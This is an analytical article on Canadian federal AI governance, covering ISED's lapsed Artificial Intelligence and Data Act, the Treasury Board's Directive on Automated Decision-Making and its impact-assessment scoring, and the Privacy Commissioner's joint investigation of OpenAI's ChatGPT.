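# Canadian federal AI governance: ISED, the Treasury Board and the Privacy Commissioner

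## The federal bodies and ISED's first attempt at an AI law, 2017 to January 2025

Canada has no general statute on artificial intelligence (AI). Three federal bodies share most of the responsibilities that such a statute might cover. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department for industry and research, makes AI policy for the economy. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet, sets the rules that departments follow when they automate their own decisions. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, an independent officer of Parliament, oversees how government and business handle personal information.

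Canadian federal law treated government and business separately before AI became a policy concern. Federal privacy law has one statute for each, whereas the European Union covers both with a single regulation. Scassa (2023) notes in *Regulating AI in Canada* that the Minister of Justice is responsible for the public-sector law and the industry minister for the private-sector one. Canada's AI rules followed the same division. The Treasury Board wrote rules for departments in 2019, and ISED began an attempt in 2022 to legislate for business, which failed in January 2025. Bill C-36, from June 2026, would move responsibility for private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to a new commission.

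### What each body can legally do

ISED can fund research, publish guidance, negotiate with other governments and prepare bills, but it has no general power to tell a company how to build or use an AI system. Parliament has to pass a statute to impose such rules. A statute binds everyone within its scope, and the courts enforce it, often after a regulator has investigated.

The Treasury Board can direct departments without a new statute because the Financial Administration Act gives it authority over administrative policy in the federal public service. It used that authority to issue the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has been in effect since April 2019. A directive is an internal administrative order, mandatory for the departments it covers. Each department's deputy minister is responsible for compliance, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) oversees it. A breach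 has administrative consequences, such as closer supervision or narrower delegated authority. A member of the public ordinarily cannot sue over the breach itself, but someone who challenges a decision in court may cite the directive as evidence that the process was unfair. The Treasury Board can also rewrite a directive without a vote in Parliament.

The Privacy Commissioner works under two statutes: the Privacy Act of 1983, for federal institutions, and the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) of 2000, for commercial activity. Under both, the Commissioner can investigate, summon witnesses and publish a non-binding finding on whether an organization broke the law. After a PIPEDA investigation, the complainant, or the Commissioner with the complainant's consent, can go to the Federal Court, which can order a company to change its practices and pay damages.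 The Privacy Act allows court applications only when an institution has refused people access to their own information. If the Commissioner finds that a department collected data unlawfully, the remedy therefore depends largely on the department's willingness to act.

Scassa calls PIPEDA's design an "ombuds model" and notes the later criticism that it lacked teeth. PIPEDA's limited penalties and powers support that criticism. The maximum fine for an offence was $100,000, according to *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, a guide for parliamentarians (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), and the Commissioner could not issue binding orders, a power the bill would have added.

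A voluntary code is even weaker. It applies only to firms that sign it, and no regulator can penalize a signatory for breaking it. However, a firm that falsely advertised its compliance might be liable for deceptive marketing.

Other federal bodies deal with AI in their own fields. Health Canada assesses medical devices that contain AI, and the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises how banks and insurers manage risks from their models. The Competition Bureau enforces the law on anti-competitive conduct and deceptive marketing, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives technical security advice.

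### From a spending strategy to a bill

ISED's work on AI began with the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2017, which funded researchers and three national institutes, in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The strategy imposed no obligations on companies. It was the first national AI strategy in the world, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, which ISED published in March 2023. By then the federal government had allocated $568 million for research, training and the development of industry standards.

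The government's proposal to regulate AI grew out of its effort to reform privacy law. In November 2020 the industry minister introduced Bill C-11 to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules, but the bill died when Parliament dissolved for the 2021 election. On 16 June 2022 the government introduced Bill C-27, which revived the earlier bill's two proposed privacy statutes and added a third statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Scassa writes that the addition surprised many people. The prime minister's instructions to the minister six months earlier had mentioned AI only in connection with standards, innovation and research.

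ISED held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing the bill. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) cites a count of more than 300 invitation-only meetings on Bill C-27 afterward, only nine of which were with members of civil society.

### How AIDA would have worked

The constitution lets Parliament regulate trade across provincial and national borders, so AIDA was limited to those who designed, developed, supplied or operated AI systems in the course of such trade. A firm covered by the bill first had to assess whether its system was "high-impact". The bill's substantive obligations depended on this assessment, but the 2022 text left Cabinet to set the test later by regulation.

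The companion document listed factors ISED had in mind for deciding which systems would count as high-impact, including the severity of possible harm, the scale of use, whether people could realistically opt out, and how well another law already dealt with the risk. Its examples included software that screens job or credit applicants, biometric identification, online recommendation systems, self-driving vehicles and hospital triage.

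According to Charland and colleagues, the firm had to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of "harm" and "biased output" from a high-impact system, then monitor whether its measures worked. It had to keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system. If use of the system caused material harm, or was likely to, the firm had to notify the minister as soon as feasible.

"Harm" meant physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual, which left out damage to a community as such. "Biased output" meant unjustified adverse treatment on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. The Government of Canada illustrated biased output with credit scoring. Income correlates with race and gender, but a lender has good reason to consider it. A system could be justified in using income to judge the ability to repay, but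 not in amplifying the underlying correlation.

Enforcement belonged to the minister, who could:

- demand a firm's records;
- order an audit at the firm's expense, where there were reasonable grounds to suspect a breach;
- order the firm to fix what the audit found;
- order it to stop using or supplying a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

Once the minister filed such an order in the Federal Court, it had the force of a court order. A company that breached its duties could be fined up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever was greater. AIDA also created separate offences, such as knowingly or recklessly supplying a system likely to cause serious harm, if the harm then occurred. The maximum fine for these offences was $25 million or 5 percent of global revenue, whichever was greater, and an individual could go to prison for up to five years less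 a day.

The bill allowed the minister to name a senior official of the department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, and to delegate to that person any of these powers except making regulations. In the 2022 version, the commissioner had only the powers the minister delegated.

ISED expected to need at least two years after the bill passed to consult on the first regulations, draft them and bring them into force. It called this approach agile. Scassa disagreed, arguing that agile regulation needs a regulator that can experiment and learn, and that AIDA had merely moved the hard choices from the statute into regulations that might never appear. She cited Canada's anti-spam law as a precedent, because twelve years after Parliament passed it, the government had still not written the regulations needed to let individuals sue under it.

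### What the bill left to the Directive

Section 3 exempted federal institutions from the Act, which "does not apply with respect to a government institution" as the Privacy Act defines one (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023, *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, a law firm's consolidation of the text). A second subsection excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, the signals-intelligence agency. Cabinet could add other federal or provincial departments and agencies to that list.

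A department would therefore have had no duties under AIDA whether it built or bought a tool for sorting benefit claims, although the vendor of a bought tool might have. The exclusion for the defence and intelligence bodies was broader than their special work would explain, because it also covered ordinary personnel management. Scassa cites the Department of National Defence, which drew press attention in 2020 when it contracted for an AI application to help with hiring.

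The Directive therefore remained the main AI-specific instrument governing departments' own conduct. It was an internal rule without the fines and court-enforceable orders that AIDA would have applied to businesses. The government defended this difference by saying that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms already holds public institutions to stricter human rights obligations. The Dais, a Toronto think tank, replied in its *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* that public-sector use of AI also requires legislation.

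The Dais had the stronger argument, and ISED's own companion document partly supports it. In that document, ISED argued for regulating business partly because people harmed by a biased system may never find out, which makes a right to complain afterwards a poor safeguard. The same is true of someone wrongly flagged by a department's system, who has a stronger claim under the Charter but is no more likely to find out about it.

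### The promoter as regulator

Throughout AIDA's time in Parliament, critics objected to the role it gave ISED. The department's job is to make Canadian industry more productive and competitive, and it had spent five years building up the AI sector. Under the bill, its minister would write the detailed rules for that sector, investigate breaches and decide on orders. Two witnesses criticized this arrangement in testimony to MPs, republished on openparliament.ca. Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of the company behind the BlackBerry, complained that the promoter of AI would also be its regulator. Sam Andrey of The Dais said it was unacceptable for the regulator to be an ISED official, and that the appointment should be made at a minimum by cabinet and ideally by Parliament.

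The government had two replies. In the companion document, it said that putting one minister in charge would let policy and enforcement evolve together as the technology changed. In The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa’s AI law still needs work*, a senior official said that not every regulator is an agent of Parliament and that the commissioners of competition and patents are also linked to ISED.

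The comparison is fair but limited. Other federal commissioners have their own agencies and statutory powers, as Scassa notes, whereas the 2022 bill gave the AI commissioner neither. Balsillie also told MPs that the Competition Bureau was seeking more independence, which makes it an awkward model for the government to cite.

Brandusescu and Sieber go further, arguing with nuclear regulation as their main example that agencies that both promote and regulate an industry inevitably favour promotion. "Inevitably" is too strong for the Canadian evidence, since AIDA never took effect and there is no record of how ISED would have enforced it. Still, a minister who declined to act against a promising Canadian firm would have been hard to challenge, and that was enough to support the critics' objection without predicting bad faith.

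### The 2023 code and the rewritten bill

The House of Commons passed Bill C-27 at second reading in April 2023 and sent it to its industry committee. When the committee took it up that autumn, ChatGPT had been public for almost a year, and the bill had no specific rules for systems like it. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the committee on 26 September that the government would consider amendments.

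The next day ISED launched a stopgap, a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or operate advanced generative AI. Signatories agreed to assess and reduce risks, test their systems, keep humans involved in oversight and be open about what the systems could do. The code included some of AIDA's proposed duties but none of its penalties.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) gave the committee the full text of the AIDA amendments on 28 November. They replaced the missing definition with a schedule of seven classes of high-impact use:

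1. employment decisions, from recruitment to termination;
2. decisions on whether, at what price and in what order to provide services to individuals;
3. biometric identification without consent, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind;
4. moderating and ranking content on online platforms;
5. health care and emergency services, except medical devices already under Health Canada's rules;
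6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them;
7. assistance to police and other peace officers in law enforcement.

Cabinet could still change the list, but only after weighing set criteria, including effects on human rights and whether another law already regulated the use adequately. The sixth and seventh classes affected the public sector indirectly, by putting duties on companies that sold systems to courts and police. Section 3 continued to exempt federal institutions themselves.

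The amendments would also have created duties for developers of general-purpose systems, which are designed for use in many fields. Before releasing such a system, a developer would have had to assess foreseeable harms, test its safeguards and have a third party assess its compliance. The developer would also have had to make its best efforts to ensure that the public could identify AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Operators of any AI system, high-impact or not, would have had to tell people they were talking to a machine if people might have mistaken it for a person.

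The government agreed to make the AI commissioner more independent, but not as independent as critics had asked. The statute would have directly given the commissioner investigative powers to enter premises, copy data, test systems and conduct or order audits. It would also have required an annual public report and allowed the Privacy Commissioner and several other regulators to share information with the new office. But the AI commissioner would still have sat inside ISED, and only the minister could have ordered a company to take remedial action, so the minister could have declined to act on a breach that an investigation had established.

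### The safety institute and the end of the bill

While AIDA was still in committee, ISED added a research body, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which Champagne launched in Montreal on 12 November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) cited disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference among the risks. The institute's budget was $50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers.

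The institute is part of ISED and draws on the National Research Council, the federal research agency. It also funds outside researchers through CIFAR. In July 2026, ISED's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* described the institute's functions as research, joint testing with foreign counterparts, and guidance for developers, users and the public. None of these functions lets it demand access to a company's model or delay the model's release. Brandusescu and Sieber object that such institutes favour technical risks over social harms like inequality and loss of privacy. The Canadian institute does work on impersonation and fraud through synthetic content, so the criticism is not entirely fair to it, but its stated programme is much narrower than the list of high-impact uses that ISED had proposed to regulate.

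Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, eight weeks after the launch. This ended the session, and with it all government bills that had not passed, including Bill C-27, which was still in committee. Some critics had foreseen the risk of tying AIDA to privacy reform. The *Joint letter of concern* to Champagne had asked him to remove AIDA from the bill, partly so that MPs would have time for the rest. The government kept the three proposed statutes together, and all three lapsed. PIPEDA remained in force, and under it the Privacy Commissioner could investigate AI companies but could not order them to do anything.

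## Rules for the government's own automated decisions, 2019 to 2026

AIDA's lapse changed little for federal departments, which continued to work under the Treasury Board's Directive. The Directive requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) before using an automated decision system, publish the results, and take precautions in proportion to the system's likely effect on people.

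### Which systems the Directive covers

A system has to meet five conditions, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out:

- a department uses it, under a legal definition that takes in about 97 federal institutions;
- the department built or bought it after 1 April 2020;
- it plays some part in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests;
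- it replaces or assists human judgment;
- it is in production, which includes a pilot that affects real clients but excludes a test on sample data.

A system can meet these conditions even if it contains no AI, and even if an officer always makes the final decision. For example, the Directive covers a language model that summarizes applicants' files for an officer who decides who qualifies for a benefit. An officer who relies on the summary may never weigh a fact that it leaves out, so the model can affect the outcome. The Directive does not cover a chatbot that points applicants to the right government web page, because the chatbot contributes nothing to the decisions on their claims.

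In other cases, whether the directive applies depends on how much judgment is left to the software. It covers a program that sorts applications by complexity using criteria the program derived itself, but not one that rejects applicants under 18 where a regulation sets that age, because that program only applies the law. Federal employees have had the same protection as the public since April 2023, when the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the rules to hiring, performance management and security screening.

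The most important exclusion from the Directive is the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt under its own statute and makes tax and benefit decisions about most adults in the country. Invest in Canada, which works to attract foreign investors, has a similar exemption. The legal definition of a department includes the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces.

National security systems are also exempt. TBS still asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow every requirement that would not injure national security, and notes that they can sometimes publish an AIA without revealing anything sensitive. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. Applying an old system to a new group of clients counts as a significant modification, but a security patch or routine retraining does not.

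### How the AIA scores a system

The department that wants the system fills in the AIA itself, at the start of the design phase and again before launch. It publishes the second version on the Open Government Portal, the federal site for public data. The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk in six areas, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

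| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total (raw impact score) | 65 | 169 |

Data can add more points to the score than the system's effects on rights, health and income can. A system that scored nothing on data could get at most 114 points, or 67 percent, so it could never reach the highest level, however serious its effects.

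The level depends on the percentage of the 169 points that the department scores. Level I covers scores up to 25 percent, Level II covers 26 to 50, Level III covers 51 to 75, and Level IV covers 76 and above.

Another 41 questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. Four of them, worth 10 points, concern consultation. The other 37, worth 67 points, concern data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department that earns at least 80 percent of these 77 points (62 in whole points) may deduct 15 percent from its raw impact score.

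A system with a raw score of 90, for example, has 53 percent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and the system moves to Level II. If the department earns only 60 points, or 78 percent of the mitigation maximum, the score gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III.

The deduction can lower a system by at most one level. It matters most near the top of the scale, where a system with 88 percent of possible risk points can still drop from Level IV to Level III.

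TBS tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on risk questions it gives a department a lower risk score for not knowing the answer. If the team in the example could not answer questions that account for six of its 90 points, its raw score would be 84, just under 50 percent, and the system would be rated Level II even with no mitigation.

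This could easily happen with a commercial product whose vendor will not describe the training data, and data is the area with the most points. The second AIA gives the team a chance to fill the gaps before launch, but the scoring gives it no incentive to do so. It would be safer to assign the highest score until the department finds the answer.

Departments also have some discretion even when they know the answers. In *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early Research Money report on the tool, the communications scholar Fenwick McKelvey said that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation. Both criticisms are stronger because the department that scores the system also wants to use it.

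### What each level requires

Some duties apply at every level. The department has to consult its lawyers from the concept stage, test the data and model for bias, monitor results and tell clients how to challenge a decision. If it buys proprietary software, it must keep the government's right to access and test the product for an audit, investigation or court case.

Other duties depend on the level. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* scaled them as follows.

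| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published details of the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Same as Level I | Individual explanation with every denial or regulatory action | Same as Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
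| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The line between Levels II and III matters most to the person affected. With two more mitigation points, the department in the worked example could have removed the human from the final decision, and it would no longer have owed a rejected applicant an individual explanation or needed its deputy head's approval. Rewarding a department for good safeguards seems reasonable, but part of the reward is permission to drop other safeguards, including the ones an applicant is most likely to notice.

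An outside peer reviewer might spot an AIA that understates a system's risk, but a system whose AIA places it at Level I gets no peer review. The Treasury Board replaced the 2023 text in June 2025, but peer review and human involvement still increase with the level, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's May 2026 description of the AIA.

### How the AIA connects to privacy law

An AIA does not replace a privacy impact assessment (PIA), the documented analysis of a program's privacy risks. A tool that helps decide business permits might need an AIA even if it involves no personal information, while a transcription tool for staff meetings might raise privacy questions but play no part in administrative decisions. Many systems need both assessments, and a completed PIA earns mitigation points in the AIA.

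The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises project teams to consult their department's access-to-information and privacy office. That office can determine whether the system uses personal information and whether an existing privacy impact assessment covers that use. It can also advise on notifying the Privacy Commissioner, which a separate Treasury Board policy requires when a new system could foreseeably affect Canadians' privacy. The notice lets the Commissioner raise concerns before launch but gives no power to stop the system. Privacy officials also review the algorithmic impact assessment before the department publishes it.

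### The fourth review: proposals and results

The Treasury Board has to review the Directive on Automated Decision-Making every two years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) began the fourth review in the summer of 2024 and took comments on its proposals until 8 January 2025. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed three large changes.

The first dealt with enforcement. Before a department launched a system, a senior official would have to approve a summary of how the system's use was fair, effective, transparent and in line with the Directive, and send it to TBS. TBS would publish an annual overview of these summaries. Under the 2023 text, a department had to publish its AIA, but nobody had to certify to TBS that the department had met its other duties.

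TBS also proposed listing unacceptable uses in a companion directive on government services and technology. Its examples included inferring emotions to judge someone's skills or risk, scoring people on their social behaviour, and taking police action based only on a predicted probability of crime.

The third change would have ended the exemption for Agents of Parliament, who report to Parliament rather than to a minister. The 2023 text exempted seven of their offices, including those of the Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer and the Privacy Commissioner.

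Smaller proposals would have changed the table above. Clients would receive notice even at Level I, and an assistant deputy minister would have to approve systems at Levels I and II. Peer reviewers would examine the AIA as well as the system, which would at least expose doubtful scores at Level II and above. Departments could no longer publish a system's specifications in an academic journal instead of commissioning a review.

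AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) asked for continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The group, which works on AI safety, took nuclear power and aviation as its models. It had advanced AI in high-stakes settings in mind, and the standard would be excessive for software that sorts permit applications. The Directive has no comparable test, even at Level IV.

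The revised Directive gave existing systems until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada. The adopted text kept some of the proposals. Departments must now approve their AIAs as well as update them, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's AIA page lists a second reporting duty under the section number the draft gave to the compliance summary. *Policy Summer Reading List*, a note from the advertising trade body IAB Canada, includes monitoring for human rights effects among the update's key elements. That requirement was in the draft but not in the 2023 text.

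There is less evidence for the other two large changes. On banned uses, the government promised in its March 2025 strategy for the public service only to identify AI capabilities it would not pursue. The June 2025 edition of the Government of Canada's scope guide does not mention Agents of Parliament among its examples of excluded institutions. This is consistent with an end to their exemption, but it is weak evidence because the guide gives only examples.

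### Evidence of compliance

Outsiders can easily check whether a department has published an AIA, more easily than they can check anything else, and departments were slow to start publishing them. Research Money cited a Globe and Mail report that only one AIA had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. TBS replied that departments were responsible for publishing their own AIAs and that more would follow.

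By August 2024, the federal employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had also put systems through the algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) process, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). The Open Government Portal includes AIAs for a Veterans Affairs mental health benefit and for the feature of the ArriveCAN border app that recognized proof of vaccination.

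These examples show that departments use the AIA, but not how many avoid it. Calculating a compliance rate would require the number of systems that should have an AIA, which the government's AI Register does not provide. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) reports that the Register's first edition, released on 28 November 2025, lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. The Register includes research projects and prototypes, which the Directive exempts. It covers only AI, so it leaves out the simpler rule-based systems that the Directive covers. It also omits AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers.

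Comparing the 42 institutions with the 97 under the Directive also reveals little, since some of the others may have had no AI to report. The Register is still an improvement, because a researcher can now look for an AI system that appears to influence decisions and ask where its AIA is. Each entry lists the system's purpose and whether a vendor built it, among other details.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), an academic study of the Register, considers whether such entries are enough for accountability. It examines human discretion, bureaucratic process and the algorithm together, because a system's effects depend on office workflows and data handling that often go undocumented. For example, an entry might accurately describe a tool that flags applications for extra scrutiny but leave out whether officers ever overrule it. The study covers what the government discloses and does not measure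 how well departments comply. The compliance reports from the fourth review could provide that information if TBS publishes its annual overview.

### Generative AI and the drive to adopt it

Most of what public servants do with generative AI, such as summarizing a news article for colleagues, falls outside the Directive because it does not affect anyone's rights. Summarizing an applicant's file may affect the applicant's rights. For everyday uses, TBS relies on its *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, first issued in 2023, which is advisory and has none of the Directive's mandatory steps. The guide asks staff to keep their use fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant, and warns them against putting personal or sensitive information into public tools.

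The preparation of the Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* is an example of the approach. The team removed names, then used Microsoft Copilot to transcribe discussions and group comments, and had analysts review and label the results. It estimated that this saved about three weeks of work.

The March 2025 strategy is mainly a plan to increase the use of AI. Under its "think AI" approach, every department must identify three areas with problems that AI has a high potential to solve, and consider AI before defaulting to conventional technology or staffing. A new Centre of Expertise would help departments find uses, prepare data and get through the required assessments. The first shared project was GCTranslate, a translation service the government launched in September 2025, according to a June 2026 Government of Canada briefing note.

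Some uses affect the public far more than translation does. The immigration department has used AI models to triage applications and identify those that qualify automatically, speeding up more than seven million routine cases.

AIDA's critics objected that ISED would both promote and regulate the AI industry, and a similar objection could be made about TBS's role within government. Its Office of the Chief Information Officer maintains the AIA and oversees compliance with the Directive, but it also published the strategy. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) even encourages departments that lack technical capacity to experiment with free online generative AI tools, within a risk-based approach.

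The government replies in the strategy that it does not want "to adopt AI at all costs" and that clear rules build the trust needed for adoption. It also promised an ethics review board to evaluate higher-risk projects at key stages. The reply has some merit, since TBS has no product to sell and a scandal over a biased benefits system would set back its own programme. But the board would belong to a governance structure that also helps to identify promising uses of AI, so it would not have the independence the objection calls for.

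A reorganization could separate the two roles. In September 2026 the prime minister announced Digital Transformation Canada, which will combine the government's main technology agency with parts of other departments and give procurement a larger role in modernization (Kervin, 2026, *Ottawa puts federal tech delivery under one roof*). *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026) quotes the announcement as saying that the new agency will take over "selected functions" of TBS. If responsibility for promoting AI moves to the agency and the Directive stays with TBS, the objection will be much weaker. If both move, the agency will have the same problem and stronger reasons to favour adoption.

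Those reasons grew in November, when the federal budget set aside $1 billion for AI in departments and services while the government continued cuts of 10 percent to the public service by 2029 (Pringle, 2026, *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*). A department with more software and fewer officers will find it harder to have a human make every final decision, and will have more to gain from an AIA score no higher than Level II.

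## The Privacy Commissioner and generative AI, 2023 to 2026

Privacy law applied to generative AI companies the whole time ISED was trying to pass AIDA, and regulators began using it well before the bill failed. On 7 December 2023, nine days after ISED sent the industry committee its AIDA amendments, the federal, provincial and territorial privacy authorities issued joint principles for generative AI (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Canadian privacy regulators launch principles for responsible development and use*, 2023). The Privacy Commissioner's office (OPC) was already investigating ChatGPT.

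### The 2023 principles

The joint text *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies*, in the copy published by the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, gives separate instructions to two groups. It says developers and providers, who train models or put them on the market, should filter personal information out of training data where possible. They should also publish the sources of that data and their legal authority for collecting it, try to break their own safeguards before attackers do, and warn customers about known failures.

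Organizations that use generative AI tools should have evidence that a tool is necessary and likely to work, not just that it might be useful. They should treat anything the tool infers about an identifiable person as personal information. They should tell people when AI contributes to a decision about them, and let them ask for a human to reconsider it.

Both groups should stay out of "no-go zones", the OPC's term for purposes it considers inappropriate whatever the safeguards. These include profiling that leads to discrimination contrary to human rights law, and uses that are likely to cause significant harm. The authorities expected that future rulings might add others:

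- creating content for malicious purposes, such as intimate images of a real person without consent;
- using chatbots to nudge people into revealing personal information;
- generating and publishing false or defamatory information about someone.

The principles interpret existing law and add no new duties. The authorities wrote "should" throughout, while noting that many of the items are legal requirements for some organizations. They also said that the text would not bind later investigations. In Canadian Lawyer's *Privacy Commissioner offers up principles for using and developing generative AI systems*, the lawyer Charles Morgan said the commissioners seemed to be "planting a stake in the ground". They had good grounds, since PIPEDA makes no exception for new technology. But a firm that read the law differently could ignore the principles until someone investigated it. The Commissioner's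 Children's Privacy Code of 20 October 2026 has the same status. Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026) describes it as guidance on how PIPEDA applies to children's data.

The principles also apply to federal departments, since they cover organizations subject to public-sector, private-sector and health privacy laws, as Mondaq's *Developing, offering and using generative AI technologies* notes. A department usually relies on the legal authority for its program where a company would rely on consent, so its first task is to document that authority. The Treasury Board's Directive lets a Level I or II system make decisions without human involvement, but the privacy authorities want people to be able to request human review of any administrative decision about them.

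Under another principle, users should choose only tools whose developers respected privacy law, including when they collected training data. This is harder for a department to follow. A department that tried ChatGPT in 2023 had no practical way to check whether OpenAI had complied, and the regulators later found that it had not.

### The ChatGPT investigation

The OPC opened its investigation of OpenAI in April 2023, after one person complained that the company had used their personal information without consent. In May it closed that complaint and began a broader investigation on its own initiative, jointly with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Those provinces have their own private-sector privacy laws, which largely replace PIPEDA for what a company does within the province.

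The four offices examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that powered ChatGPT at the time. They interviewed OpenAI employees and tested the chatbot in the OPC's laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational concerns. The offices therefore could not directly assess whether the company's privacy measures for its training data worked, according to the full report of 6 May 2026, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

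OpenAI also argued that Canadian law did not apply to anything it did before releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because it had no staff or premises in Canada. The offices replied that the company had built ChatGPT partly from Canadians' personal information and still held that data.

On the merits, they first asked whether OpenAI had handled personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The factors in this test are the sensitivity of the data, the company's need for it, the effectiveness of the practice, whether a less invasive method was available at comparable cost, and whether the benefits justified the loss of privacy.

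The offices found that building a chatbot was an appropriate purpose. They also found it appropriate to train on users' conversations, because OpenAI used a small subset, separated it from user accounts and filtered out some identifiers. They found its collection of data from the web and from licensed datasets inappropriate. OpenAI had removed pirated and pornographic material and, for GPT-4, some sites that compile personal details, but it had not screened out social media or websites aimed at children. The offices concluded that a dataset of trillions of words from such sources necessarily contained medical details, political opinions and information about children.

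OpenAI replied that no less invasive method could produce a highly capable model. It cited a Google experiment with differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one piece of training data. The resulting model was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The offices were not persuaded. OpenAI had since built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers before training, and they thought this showed that a less invasive method would have been available for the old models. That inference is weak, because a tool built years later is little evidence of what was feasible in 2022, or at what cost. The offices had a better argument about the categories of websites that OpenAI left in, since it could have excluded children's sites, for example, without any new technology.

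The OPC also relied heavily on the masking tool in deciding to treat the problem as resolved for newer models. In OpenAI's own tests on a public set of synthetic text, the tool found 98 to 99 percent of the personal information, with a false positive rate of 3 to 6 percent, after some tuning on the same dataset. These are good results, but real web text is messier, and missing 1 or 2 percent of the personal information in trillions of words would leave a great deal unmasked.

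### Consent and publicly available data

PIPEDA requires consent unless an exception applies. Consent can be implied, but regulators generally expect express consent if the information is sensitive, the use falls outside what people would reasonably expect, or the use creates a meaningful risk of significant harm. OpenAI said it had implied consent to train on web data, citing the benefits of AI, the notice in its privacy policy and the impossibility of contacting everyone mentioned in an unstructured dataset.

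The law has an exception to its consent requirement for "publicly available" information, but regulations limit this to certain kinds of source, such as directories, registries and some publications. The OPC had decided in an earlier case that social media profiles do not qualify. OpenAI suggested that the exception might cover some of its licensed news archives, but licensed data made up less than 1 percent of the training data, so the company still needed consent for nearly all of it.

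The dispute therefore depended on what people could have expected. OpenAI cited a 2025 Alberta decision about the facial recognition company Clearview AI, in which the court said that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts. The offices replied that a search engine leads readers to an existing page, whereas ChatGPT generates new text that may be false. Few people had heard of such a product when OpenAI was collecting its data. Much of the information was years old, and some of it came from people who had posted about someone else. A person who later deleted a post could not remove it from OpenAI's copy.

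The offices agreed on this much, but the OPC reached a different conclusion about the future, accepting that OpenAI may now rely on implied consent for web data. Its reasons were that the public is now more familiar with how companies train AI and that the new measures, including the masking tool, greatly reduce the risk. It acknowledged that some private individuals' information would remain in the data, including posts by third parties.

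The argument that people are now familiar with scraping is the weaker of the two. They learned about it partly because companies did it without valid consent, and knowing about a practice is different from agreeing to it. Someone whose former classmate wrote about them on a forum in 2009 is no better able to refuse than before. The OPC's conclusion is easier to defend on the ground that little identifiable information will reach the models. That defence depends on the masking tool, so the lack of outside testing of the tool is more serious.

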